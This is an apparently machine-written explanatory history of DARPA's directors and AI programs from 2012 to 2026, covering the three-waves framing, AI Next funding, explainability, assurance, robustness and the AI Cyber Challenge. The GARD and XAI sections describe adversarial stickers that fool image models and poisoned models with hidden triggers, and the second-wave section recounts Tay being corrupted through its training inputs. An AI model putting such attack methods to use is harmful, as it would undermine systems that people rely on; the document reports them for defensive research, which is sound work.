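# DARPA's directors and the agency's AI programs, 2012–2026

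## The directors, the "three waves" of AI and the AI Next campaign

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, funds high-risk research for the US military. Its mission is to ensure that the United States creates technological surprises for its rivals rather than being surprised by them. *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (Walker, 2018) traces this mission to a commitment by President Eisenhower. The agency has funded artificial intelligence since the 1960s. Between 2012 and 2026, as machine learning moved from the laboratory into general use, five directors had to decide how the agency should respond to a technology that performs well on average but sometimes fails in unexpected ways.

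### How DARPA works and who has led it

DARPA organizes its work into programs, research efforts that last a few years and have a set goal, budget and measures of success. A program manager, who usually stays at the agency for three to five years, proposes and runs each one. Program managers work in technical offices, and the Information Innovation Office (I2O) runs much of the work on AI and cybersecurity. Teams from companies, universities and government laboratories do the research. *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a set of slides by the agency's deputy director, Highnam (2018), shows 67% of DARPA's budget going to industry and 17% to universities, out of a request of $3.4 billion for fiscal 2019. Universities received a larger share of the agency's AI research money. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*, Highnam put that share at 34% in fiscal 2018, compared with 36%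 for larger businesses and 14% for small ones.

A director's main power is over which programs DARPA runs. Stephen Winchell, the current director, described how the agency evaluates them at a conference in May 2026, as Zoldi reported in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* A proposal has to state in plain words what the researchers want to do, and explain how people do it today, what technical insight makes the new approach better, and which measurements would prove or disprove the idea. The agency's leaders then keep asking whether a program is moving fast enough and taking the right kind of risk.

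The director's authority has considerable limits. Congress decides DARPA's funding, sometimes in detail. In one DARPA budget line for fiscal 2019, Congress added $25 million for AI and cut about $15 million in general reductions, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The director answers to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and cannot make the Army, Navy or Air Force use what a program produces. DARPA can only seek agreements with future users, as Highnam told the senators. Directors also inherit most of their programs, because a program often outlasts the person who approved it.

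| Head of DARPA | Term | AI milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Arati Prabhakar | July 2012 – January 2017 | Cyber Grand Challenge final and call for explainable AI research (both August 2016) |
| Steven Walker (acting until November 2017) | January 2017 – January 2020 | AI Exploration (July 2018), AI Next (September 2018) |
| Peter Highnam (acting) | January – September 2020 | AlphaDogfight Trials, simulated air combat between AI and a human pilot (August 2020) |
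| Victoria Coleman | September 2020 – January 2021 | AI Next continues |
| Peter Highnam (acting) | January – March 2021 | AI Next continues |
| Stefanie Tompkins | March 2021 – January 2025 | AI Forward and start of the AI Cyber Challenge (both 2023) |
| Rob McHenry (acting) | January – May 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge continues |
| Stephen Winchell | since May 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final (August 2025), AI Forge (2026) |

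The agency changed heads four times in the 14 months from January 2020. Coleman, a computer scientist who had run the satellite-data company Atlas AI, left when the administration changed after about four months, too little time to start a program and see a result. The turnover probably harmed the AI work less than one might expect, because Highnam ran the agency during both gaps between directors, and Walker had credited him with leading AI Next. Winchell took office as the 24th director on 20 May 2025 (DARPA, 2025) and still held the post when he spoke at the conference on 3 May 2026.

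### Prabhakar on errors no human would make

Prabhakar started as director on 30 July 2012, according to Pellerin's *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success* (2012), and held the post when neural networks overtook older methods of recognizing images and speech. She attributed the advance to new graphics chips, new algorithms and above all the quantity of data available for training, ExecutiveGov reported. She gave her fullest public judgment of AI at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI* (2016) quotes her as saying that AI was "very, very powerful" and valuable to the military, but "still quite fundamentally limited".

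Breaking Defense's *Jammers, Not Terminators* (2016) gives her evidence, two photographs with captions written by software. The software correctly described the first, which shows a construction worker in an orange vest beside a road. It captioned the second, which shows a baby holding a toothbrush, "a young boy is holding a baseball bat". Prabhakar said image systems were by then statistically better than people at some recognition tasks, but when they erred they were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She called this a critically important caution about where and how to use the then-current generation of AI.

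The argument is more about the kind of error than the error rate. An officer who relies on a human analyst has a fair idea of what the analyst might get wrong, and can double-check the hard cases. A good average gives the officer little help in deciding when to check a system that handles a difficult image and then fails on an easy one. Prabhakar wanted users to embrace the technology and stay "completely clear-eyed" about its limits, as Identity Week's *DARPA director cautious over AI biometrics* quoted her from the same talk. She also expected people to keep a role in military decisions as the technology advanced.

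One bad caption is thin evidence. It proves that such failures happen, but not how often they happen or whether better training would remove them. Prabhakar's proposed remedy was more specific. In her slides, *Powerful But Limited*, she sketched an "explainable" system that would identify a cat and then point to its fur, whiskers and claws. The person using it should be able to say "I know when it will succeed/fail". That standard is demanding because the explanation must help people predict mistakes, not just give a plausible account of a past decision.

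### The three waves

The same slides divided AI into three waves, a scheme that I2O's director, John Launchbury, developed from 2015 to explain his office's research. Launchbury had founded Galois, a company that applies formal methods (mathematical proof that software has a stated property), before he joined DARPA in 2014. He became director of I2O in September 2015. Later I2O directors included Brian Pierce, William Scherlis and Kathleen Fisher.

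Launchbury rated each wave on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. His example in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the tax-preparation program TurboTax, for which lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules that a computer can apply to one person's figures. Such systems reason well within their subject, but they learn nothing and cope badly with the physical world. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, no vehicle got further than eight miles, in part because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished the course a year later, which Launchbury credited to machine learning and its probabilistic treatment of information.

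Launchbury illustrated the second wave, statistical learning, with face recognition. He described each photograph as a point in a space with many dimensions. Photographs of one face cluster together, but the clusters for different faces are tangled together. A neural network passes the data through a series of layers, each of which stretches and squashes the space a little, until the clusters separate. Training starts from random calculations. The computer compares the network's answer with the right one, adjusts the calculations slightly and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

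He summarized the result as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Besides the baseball bat, he used an image of a panda to which an engineer had added a pattern too faint for people to see. The software then identified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Another example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, it became abusive, and Microsoft withdrew it after 24 hours. The two examples show that an attacker can manipulate a model's inputs, as with the panda, or its training data, as with Tay. Both kinds of attack became subjects of DARPA programs.

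The third wave, contextual adaptation, did not yet exist as a working technology. Launchbury expected its systems to build explanatory models of the things they deal with. In his handwriting example, a second-wave system needs tens of thousands of samples to learn the digits. A third-wave system would need only one or two, because it would have models of how a hand moves to form a 4 or a 9 and could compare a new mark with each. It could also use those models to explain its answer.

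The first two waves therefore sort existing systems by how engineers build them, while the third is largely a list of abilities that DARPA wanted, with a guess about how to get them. The label also shifted. In 2018 Highnam described the waves as "describe, recognize, explain", where "explain" referred to contextual reasoning. It remained unclear whether a third-wave system only had to reason, adapt and explain itself, or had to do so through explicit models of cause and effect. Nobody needed to settle that in 2018, because no system did either very well.

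### What Walker announced

Walker made the third wave DARPA's stated goal on 7 September 2018, when he announced the AI Next campaign in his closing remarks at the agency's 60th-anniversary symposium. The campaign aimed to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving" (DARPA, 2018). Walker complained that existing "machines lack contextual reasoning capabilities, and their training must cover every eventuality", which he called costly and ultimately impossible. According to the announcement, second-wave systems also offered limited performance guarantees and could not explain their results to users.

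Besides pursuing the third wave, Walker wanted to apply current AI to security problems and to analyze current systems thoroughly enough to give the guarantees that safety-critical military equipment requires, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," Highnam told reporters the following summer, according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019).

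DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page sets out five areas of work:

- new capabilities, including the automation of slow Pentagon procedures
- robust AI, because "the failure modes of AI technologies are poorly understood"
- adversarial AI, meaning defense against manipulated inputs, corrupted training data and attacks on the software
- high-performance AI, which needs less electricity and less labeled data
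- next-generation AI, which can explain its actions and use common sense

At the launch, DARPA counted more than 20 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it, for example to share radio spectrum or to find and patch software flaws. Many were already running. Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* named three of these, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Communicating with Computers, and a program on machine learning for radio signals.

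The newest element was AI Exploration, which DARPA had introduced in July 2018 to fund small, quick studies. The agency would post a topic, give researchers 30 days to respond and make awards within another 60. Each award was worth up to $1 million, and the team had 18 months to establish whether its idea was feasible. Highnam reported that the first round made 48 awards worth $45 million in total, and that the time from announcement to award averaged less than 90 days, so the agency met its target on average. He attributed the speed to a type of contract that frees DARPA from most ordinary procurement rules.

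Some of the campaign's other goals were unusually easy to check. DARPA wanted to vet a person for a security clearance in a week and to approve a software system for military use in a day. Highnam's slides added the goals of designing chips ten times faster with fewer people and finding a way to bridge a break in the spinal cord. DARPA now marks AI Next as complete. Its campaign page still lists clearances and software approval among the key areas, but it omits the one-week and one-day targets and gives no result for either. The page doesn't assess the campaign as a whole either, so its outcome has to be judged from the individual programs, which did set measures of success.

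### How much of the $2 billion was new

DARPA described AI Next as an investment of "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs". Walker, in the magazine's account of his speech, called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would comprise all of the agency's AI investments. Both figures included existing programs, but Biometric Update's *U.S. Department of Defense will invest up to $2 billion in AI* reported that the newly announced billions would fund projects in addition to those already under way.

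The agency's later budgets do not fit that reading. The White House's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries* lists $459 million for DARPA's AI research in fiscal 2021, an increase of $50 million, which puts the 2020 figure at about $409 million. At the 2020 rate, DARPA would spend slightly more than $2 billion on AI in total over five years, which is roughly the headline number. AIP's *FY20 Budget Request* put the requested increase for the whole agency in 2020 at $129 million, which left no room for billions in additional AI spending.

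Some of the money was new, and the 2019 budget documents allow an estimate for one part of it. DARPA's project for artificial intelligence and "human-machine symbiosis" received $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in 2019, including the $25 million that Congress added. For 2020 the agency asked for $161.2 million. Three new programs accounted for $63.7 million of the request, nearly all of the year's increase. DARPA also planned to keep the project's funding above $160 million a year through 2024. That plan would have given the project about $520 million more over the five years from 2020 than funding at the 2018 level.

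That sum overstates the growth in AI spending, because two programs that used machine learning on radio signals were winding down in a neighboring project of the same budget line. Their funding fell by $29.6 million in 2020, while the AI project's rose by $64.3 million, for a net gain of about $35 million. DARPA's AI programs in other budget lines may also have grown or shrunk. Calculating exactly how much of the $2 billion was new money would require a total for the agency's AI spending before the campaign, counted in the same way, but on the available figures it was probably less than half.

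The number of programs is just as uncertain. Walker said in 2018 that 80 of the agency's 250 programs were related to AI, which matches the sum of the 20 and 60 in the announcement. The *AI Next* entry on DARPA's historical timeline gives the number as "some 50 new and existing programs". According to Zoldi's report of the 2026 speech, DARPA launched 130 programs with its $2 billion investment. That count may include AI Exploration projects and later programs, but Zoldi gave no breakdown. "Launched" also cannot be right for the many programs that were older than the campaign.

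Winchell also credited those programs with laying the groundwork for capabilities that are now changing commerce and defense. DARPA has a better claim to that credit for its earlier work. Prabhakar's slides link the agency's neural-network research of 1991 and its deep learning program of 2010 to the AI laboratories of Facebook and Baidu. AI Next began a year after Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

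### The forecast, eight years on

Highnam (2019) stated the campaign's technical assumption most sharply in *DARPA's Seminal Role in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the "real breakthrough" in AI would not come until machines acquired common sense, and that until then AI systems would remain "powerful but limited tools". In October 2018 DARPA started the Machine Common Sense program to pursue common sense in two ways. One was to build models that learn about objects, places and other agents as small children do, and to test them against milestones from developmental psychology. The other was to build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web, and to test it on questions that reflect what an average adult knows.

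The breakthrough came instead from companies that trained large language models, which learn to predict text, with far more data and computing power than anyone had used before. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability Launchbury had expected only from the third wave. Later models, trained further on problems whose answers a computer can check, work through long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming. They are still neural networks that adjust their calculations example by example, the method Launchbury had described as second-wave. Walker was right that the machines of 2018 lacked contextual reasoning, but he and Highnam underestimated how much of it would come from scaling up existing technology.

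Launchbury can be partly defended because he had said that the first two waves would have to come together, and current systems combine them to a degree when a language model writes a program, runs it and corrects itself from the result. After ChatGPT arrived, Launchbury's *The Trajectory of AI* returned to the three waves as a framework for understanding language models. Much of the third wave has arrived if it means systems that adapt to context and reason about it, but it mostly has not if it means systems that engineers design around explicit explanatory models. The forecast fits both outcomes, so it was a poor guide to which method would win, though it was useful for organizing a research portfolio.

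The campaign's division of labor between DARPA and industry did not hold for general reasoning either. Walker wanted DARPA to build on private AI work and take on problems that were too risky for industry or offered too little short-term return. General reasoning looked like such a problem in 2018, but it became the product that companies spent the most to develop.

The complaints about guarantees and explanations have held up much better. The claim that such systems cannot provide explanations is out of date as DARPA worded it, since a language model will explain any answer on request. But a fluent explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer, and it does not by itself meet Prabhakar's test of letting the user know when the system will fail. There has been less progress on guarantees. Better average performance does not ensure that a system will stay within safe limits.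 Highnam told the Senate in 2019 that engineers could make an autonomous vehicle more flexible by adding machine learning, but would have to think hard before putting it on the street or in the air without that assurance.

This was more a description of AI in 2018 than a prediction, and businesses and armed forces have adopted AI widely without the guarantees. That adoption suggests the missing guarantees matter less in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about weapons, aircraft or power grids, where a single failure can do great damage. In his 2026 speech, Winchell still listed formal methods for verifying the behavior of AI models among the work that commercial developers cannot or will not do.

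## DARPA programs that tested whether AI can be trusted

DARPA was already working on the missing guarantees before AI Next gathered that work under one name, and it returned to them in 2026 with AI Forge. Its programs took different approaches, which are easier to compare if explanation, proof, testing, and trust are kept distinct. An explanation gives a person reasons for what a system did. A proof shows mathematically that a system, or a simplified model of it, has a stated property under stated assumptions, and this can be done even for a neural network that nobody can explain. A test shows how the system behaved in the cases someone tried. Trust is an attitude of the user, and a pilot can trust software that nobody has proved safe. It helps only when it matches how reliable the system is.

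### Explainable AI

David Gunning designed the Explainable AI program (XAI) under Prabhakar. Research ran from 2017 to 2021, through Walker's term and into Tompkins's, and Matt Turek managed the program for about its last two years. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed questions a user would want to ask a machine-learning system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Some teams built models that people could read directly, some trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, and some probed a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it.

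Whether an explanation works depends on the person receiving it, so the teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, according to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked on their own, many online.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch software play a simple strategy game. The software controlled a tank and had to attack one of four targets each turn. It had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. One group of participants saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the software's estimates. A third saw the game with bars showing how many points the software predicted it would gain or lose from each move, and for what. The fourth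 saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants guessed the next move before seeing it. They then described in writing how the software chose its moves.

People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The software had learned to expect penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. But in every group, accuracy in guessing the next move varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the session. Prabhakar had wanted users to know when a system would succeed or fail, but these participants could not reliably predict what it would do.

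The same laboratory got a stronger result by changing what people did with the explanations. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises. Participants said what they thought should happen, watched what happened, and wrote down why. In a comparison where everyone had the same explanations, those who followed this routine reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who did not. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

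Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) found in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that explanations improved performance as well as understanding. Participants defended a base in a small StarCraft II game and could hand some of their marines to an AI helper. The researchers had planted faults that made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds. One planted rule made it stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying explanations of the helper's past actions, participants chose better when to use it, and many learned to lure enemies out of that corner. The same people played before and after the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain, although the team found no significant improvement without explanations. A more serious limitation is that a planted rule is unusually easy to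 explain.

In an earlier experiment, this team trained software to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person, then tried to explain its moves by testing what it would do in slightly different circumstances. The results made no sense. When the researchers removed enemies from the game or moved the player to another part of the board, the score fell sharply. The software had memorized good moves for familiar situations, and Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so. The failed attempt to explain its moves led the team to a weakness that good scores had hidden.

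Turek's summary is also mixed. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. In a study of collapsed lungs by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain the algorithm's decisions could predict those decisions better than they could predict the condition. Patients benefit from this only if radiologists use what they learn about the algorithm to overrule it when it is wrong.

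Later research gives reason to doubt that this happens often. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice.

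This is the most serious objection to the program's premise, but it doesn't apply to the program's best results. Haag covered only classification tasks and left out studies in which people saw explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one. The StarCraft players and the after-action reviewers used explanations to study a system's habits, which is closer to training than to reading an explanation with each recommendation. Training takes time, however. The StarCraft team's first, more complicated scenario had limited success because a novice could not learn all of the AI's behavior in about an hour, and a large language model has a far wider range of behavior to learn than a game-playing helper does.

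Language models also made false but convincing explanations a more pressing problem. Turek discussed this in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a published conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said that people also make up explanations after the fact. That is true but only a partial defense, because colleagues and commanders have long experience of how people go wrong.

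XAI left a public toolkit of code and papers, and Turek credited the program with helping to establish the research field. XAI's influence on the questions researchers ask is easier to see than any effect on military equipment.

### Assured Autonomy and ANSR

Assured Autonomy sought evidence that a system would stay safe, whether or not anyone could explain it. DARPA announced the program in August 2017, while Walker was acting director, and Sandeep Neema managed it (DARPA, 2017). DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives the goal as "continual assurance", meaning that engineers assemble evidence during design and keep checking it while the system operates. Earlier safety methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

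Aviation shows why those methods fail. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the aim for safety-critical systems as showing "that there are no surprises". Under the industry's software standard, engineers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace the code to the requirements, then run tests to find any code that is never exercised. But nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement, and a handful of tests can exercise the whole network without revealing what it will do with an unfamiliar image.

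Boeing supplied a test case, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the center line of a runway or taxiway using pictures from a camera on the wing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a neural network called TaxiNet that estimates from each picture the aircraft's distance from the center line in meters and the angle of its nose to that line. A conventional controller uses these two numbers to steer. Engineers understand such controllers well, so most of the uncertainty lies in the network, which learns from a finite set of images but has to work in any light and weather.

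Engineers can look for failures in simulation before the aircraft moves. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team did this with a flight simulator. They described runway scenes in a programming language that can vary the conditions, and their software, VerifAI, searched automatically for conditions that made the aircraft stray far from the centerline or leave the runway. The team sorted the failures by type, ran further tests to confirm their causes, and used the results to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance.

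This is still testing, because a search that finds no more failures doesn't show that none exist. A proof would have to cover every image the camera might take, and engineers have no exact mathematical description of those images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore divides the aircraft's possible positions into a finite set of states and treats the camera and network as a source of uncertain estimates of the current state. A computer can then calculate the probability that the whole system behaves safely. Even an exact calculation can give the wrong result if the probabilities used in it are wrong, for instance if they come from clear days and the aircraft taxis in rain.

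Another option is to use a smaller network. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version of the taxiing network with more than two million adjustable parameters. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), researchers shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels and trained a network with 32 hidden units, partly so that a verification program could check it faster. A network this small, using such coarse images, may be able to follow a painted line but probably couldn't recognize a person standing on it.

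Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, could not prove the network safe, so it surrounded the network with monitors. One monitor tracks the aircraft's position from GPS. If GPS fails or becomes too uncertain, conventional image-processing software looks for the center line, and if that fails too, inertial sensors estimate the position from the aircraft's acceleration. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct.

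To test the arrangement, the engineers deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also ran one trained on afternoon images at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that Boeing then tried the program's methods on a small test aircraft. While taxiing, the aircraft detected an obstacle and went around it, and it stopped when something obscured the camera. None of these demonstrations gives a failure rate. Neema said that "important work needs to be done" before anyone could deploy the technology.

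Cofer himself raised the main objection, that engineers may not be able to build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network they guard. They can for taxiing, because GPS and a painted line offer independent ways to measure position. Cofer argued that the network is still useful in such cases because it supplies accuracy and efficiency, while the monitors are there for safety. This division of labor is reasonable where a cruder method can recognize danger, but it offers much less where only a learned system can.

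The program's later work on avoiding other aircraft used position data instead of images, which made more direct proof possible. Cofer (2023) reported in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a verification tool confirmed that Boeing's collision-avoidance network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction and dangerously close, within 2,750 meters. It also found that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a fault that ordinary testing could have missed. The team combined such checks with run-time monitors, which it demonstrated on both a sound network and an intentionally defective one.

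Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which was under way during Tompkins's term, combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules to try to make the learned part of a system easier to verify, much as Launchbury had expected the first two waves of AI to come together. The Collins team planned to use this approach for autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance, with contracts stating what each component may assume and must deliver. Cofer described the project's aims in 2023 but reported no measurements of whether the hybrid is easier to assure than a neural network with monitors around it.

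Outside DARPA, these ideas have gone furthest in civil aviation. Collins worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how formal methods could support the certification of machine learning, and published a report in April 2023. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing later worked with the same agency to demonstrate automated taxiing and runway safety systems, using a Cessna Caravan at a NASA research center. The project was meant to establish what regulators should require. Cofer expected approval to come first for small networks with a few numerical inputs, or for uses where failure does little harm. Vision is where machine learning has most to offer an aircraft, but vision systems would remain difficult to approve for critical roles.

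### GARD and deliberate attacks

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which continued into Tompkins's term, looked for defenses against deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs by an enemy who might study the model for weaknesses. An attacker can add noise to an image, as in Launchbury's panda example, or use knowledge of the model to design a sticker that hides an object or causes the model to mislabel it. Turek's example for CSIS was a tank that a model misclassifies as a school bus.

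GARD's researchers developed new defenses, some of them with Google, and released open-source tools. DARPA also gave tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them to military needs. Turek called the defenses state of the art but gave no success rates, which would mean little without a description of the attacks. A defense that stops a known sticker may fail against someone who knows how the defense works and designs a new one. Public tools let outsiders try to break a defense before an enemy does, but surviving their attempts doesn't provide the guarantee in the program's name.

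XAI included work on poisoned models, whose training an attacker has corrupted so that a hidden trigger causes errors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps a person look for possible triggers. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than automated detectors, according to Turek. The team also found that an attack does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

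### Air Combat Evolution

In August 2020, while Highnam was acting director, an AI pilot defeated a human combat pilot in a simulated dogfight at the AlphaDogfight Trials. The trials were the starting point for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which later put autonomous software into the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Force and its Test Pilot School supported the flights, which included dogfighting within visual range.

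The simulated win showed that software could outfly a skilled pilot under the contest's rules, which Turek told CSIS included some additional constraints. It did not show whether the software could cope with real sensors, or with an opponent who behaved unlike anything in its training. The Amidar experiment gives reason for doubt, because its software also played well until researchers changed small details of the game. Test flights partly address this doubt because they use real aircraft in real air. But they take place on controlled ranges with safety precautions, so they are weaker evidence of how the software would perform in combat against an enemy looking for its weaknesses.

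Turek thought air combat was a sensible place to start because physics limits what an aircraft can do and no child will run out in front of one. If he was right, success in the air is weak evidence that autonomy would work on a crowded road.

A pilot's trust has to be measured separately from the aircraft's performance. XAI had found that early experiences with an AI system can lead people to trust it too much or too little, and some of the StarCraft players wanted to give up on their helper after a few failures. Turek suggested planning a user's first encounters with a system so that trust settles at the right level. A useful measure for pilots would compare the decision to hand over control with how well the software then flies, since a pilot could also place high trust in software that flies badly.

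DARPA followed ACE with AIR, which extends the work to air combat beyond visual range. Companies have no commercial reason to run such experiments, so air combat is a clearer example than general reasoning of DARPA doing research that they would not.

### MediFor and SemaFor

Media Forensics (MediFor) dealt with whether people can trust images and video that a person or AI may have manipulated. It began in 2016 under Prabhakar and ran until 2020. David Doermann, the program manager, started it partly in response to Photoshop, before AI-generated images became common. The program's algorithms gave each image or video a numerical integrity score, so that an organization could sort a large collection and examine the most suspicious items first. DARPA passed algorithms to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center for assessment.

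A score of that kind gives little information about meaning, because an unaltered photograph can still deceive if the caption assigns it to the wrong battle. Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which Turek designed and DARPA started in 2020, also examined whether an item really came from its stated source and whether someone made it to do harm. Turek told CSIS that malicious intent was "super difficult to define" and probably the program's hardest problem.

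The wider scope was also a hedge against better generators. If AI eventually helps make most images, detecting its use will be of little value, even when the detector is right. Evidence that an image came from a particular news agency or software tool would still help a viewer decide whether to believe it. Attribution is also limited, since anonymous footage from a war zone may be genuine but have no source anyone can confirm. When asked in March 2024 whether authentication would stay ahead of forgery, Turek said it was difficult to say.

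SemaFor was due to wind down later that year, and DARPA was releasing some of its algorithms as open-source examples for companies to build on. Turek did not want the government to be the only funder of such defenses, and expected insurers and online retailers to need them too.

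## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

Detecting software flaws is easier to score than detecting deceptive images, because anyone can run the software on a suspect input and see whether it crashes. DARPA took advantage of this in two public contests, nine years apart, for cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), its term for systems that find, confirm and repair security flaws without human help.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

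The first contest ended under Prabhakar on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final. Each team's system ran on a supercomputer with no outside connection while its builders watched. The systems searched for flaws in code that nobody had analyzed before, repaired their own copies, and proved what they had found by attacking their opponents' copies. According to Communications of the ACM, the budget was $55 million, and availability was a multiplier in the scoring, so a repair that broke the software could greatly reduce a team's score.

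Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. Xandra, from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second with 262,036, and Shellphish, a student team from Santa Barbara, came third. One system found a version of a notorious flaw in the email software Sendmail, which researchers had studied because automated tools kept missing it. Prabhakar said the aim was to "break past the reactive patch cycle we're living in today" (DARPA, 2016).

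Mayhem then entered DEF CON's tournament for human hackers and finished last of 15. The program manager, Mike Walker (not Steven Walker, the later director), had expected this. He said that the systems worked only on a very simple research operating system and used enormous computing power on small example services, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA*. Their bugs were also less complex than real ones. Prabhakar promised some foundation of security, "not invulnerability." The contest had shown that a machine could do the whole job on simplified software, but it was still unknown whether one could do it on the large, untidy projects that people use.

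### From 42 entrants to seven

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023, under Tompkins. Andrew Carney managed it, and the health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million. The contest used real open-source projects written in C and Java, and teams could use large language models, which were not available for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 for each finalist.

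Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*, for which they studied the finalists' code and the organizers' database. They count 42 entrants. In the semifinal of August 2024, the systems worked on altered versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that together the systems found 22 synthetic vulnerabilities, patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite. Seven teams advanced, with $2 million each. To accept the money and compete in the final, they had to agree to release their systems as open source.

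The scored final began in late June 2025, a month after Winchell took office, and ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In some challenges the system had to search an entire project for flaws, and in others it received a recent code change and had to find any flaw the change introduced. To keep language models from recalling answers from their training data, the organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modeling them on historical ones.

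### How a cyber reasoning system works

A CRS first compiles the project with extra checks that stop the software as soon as it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not. The CRS also needs a harness, a short piece of code that passes test data to one part of the project. The organizers supplied harnesses for all the scored challenges.

The system then starts fuzzing, feeding the software many varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. All seven finalists ran many fuzzers in parallel. A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them to reach more. But random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and the software rejects most malformed files before they reach the deeper code. Six teams therefore had an LLM read the code and generate better starting inputs, usually by writing a small script.

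LLMs also searched for flaws directly. In five systems, they worked with conventional code scanners to list suspicious places in the code and discard the unlikely ones. Five systems had an LLM agent that used tools such as code search to construct an input that would reach and trigger a flaw. The LLM agents and fuzzers helped each other, because even an agent's failed attempt could give a fuzzer a useful starting point.

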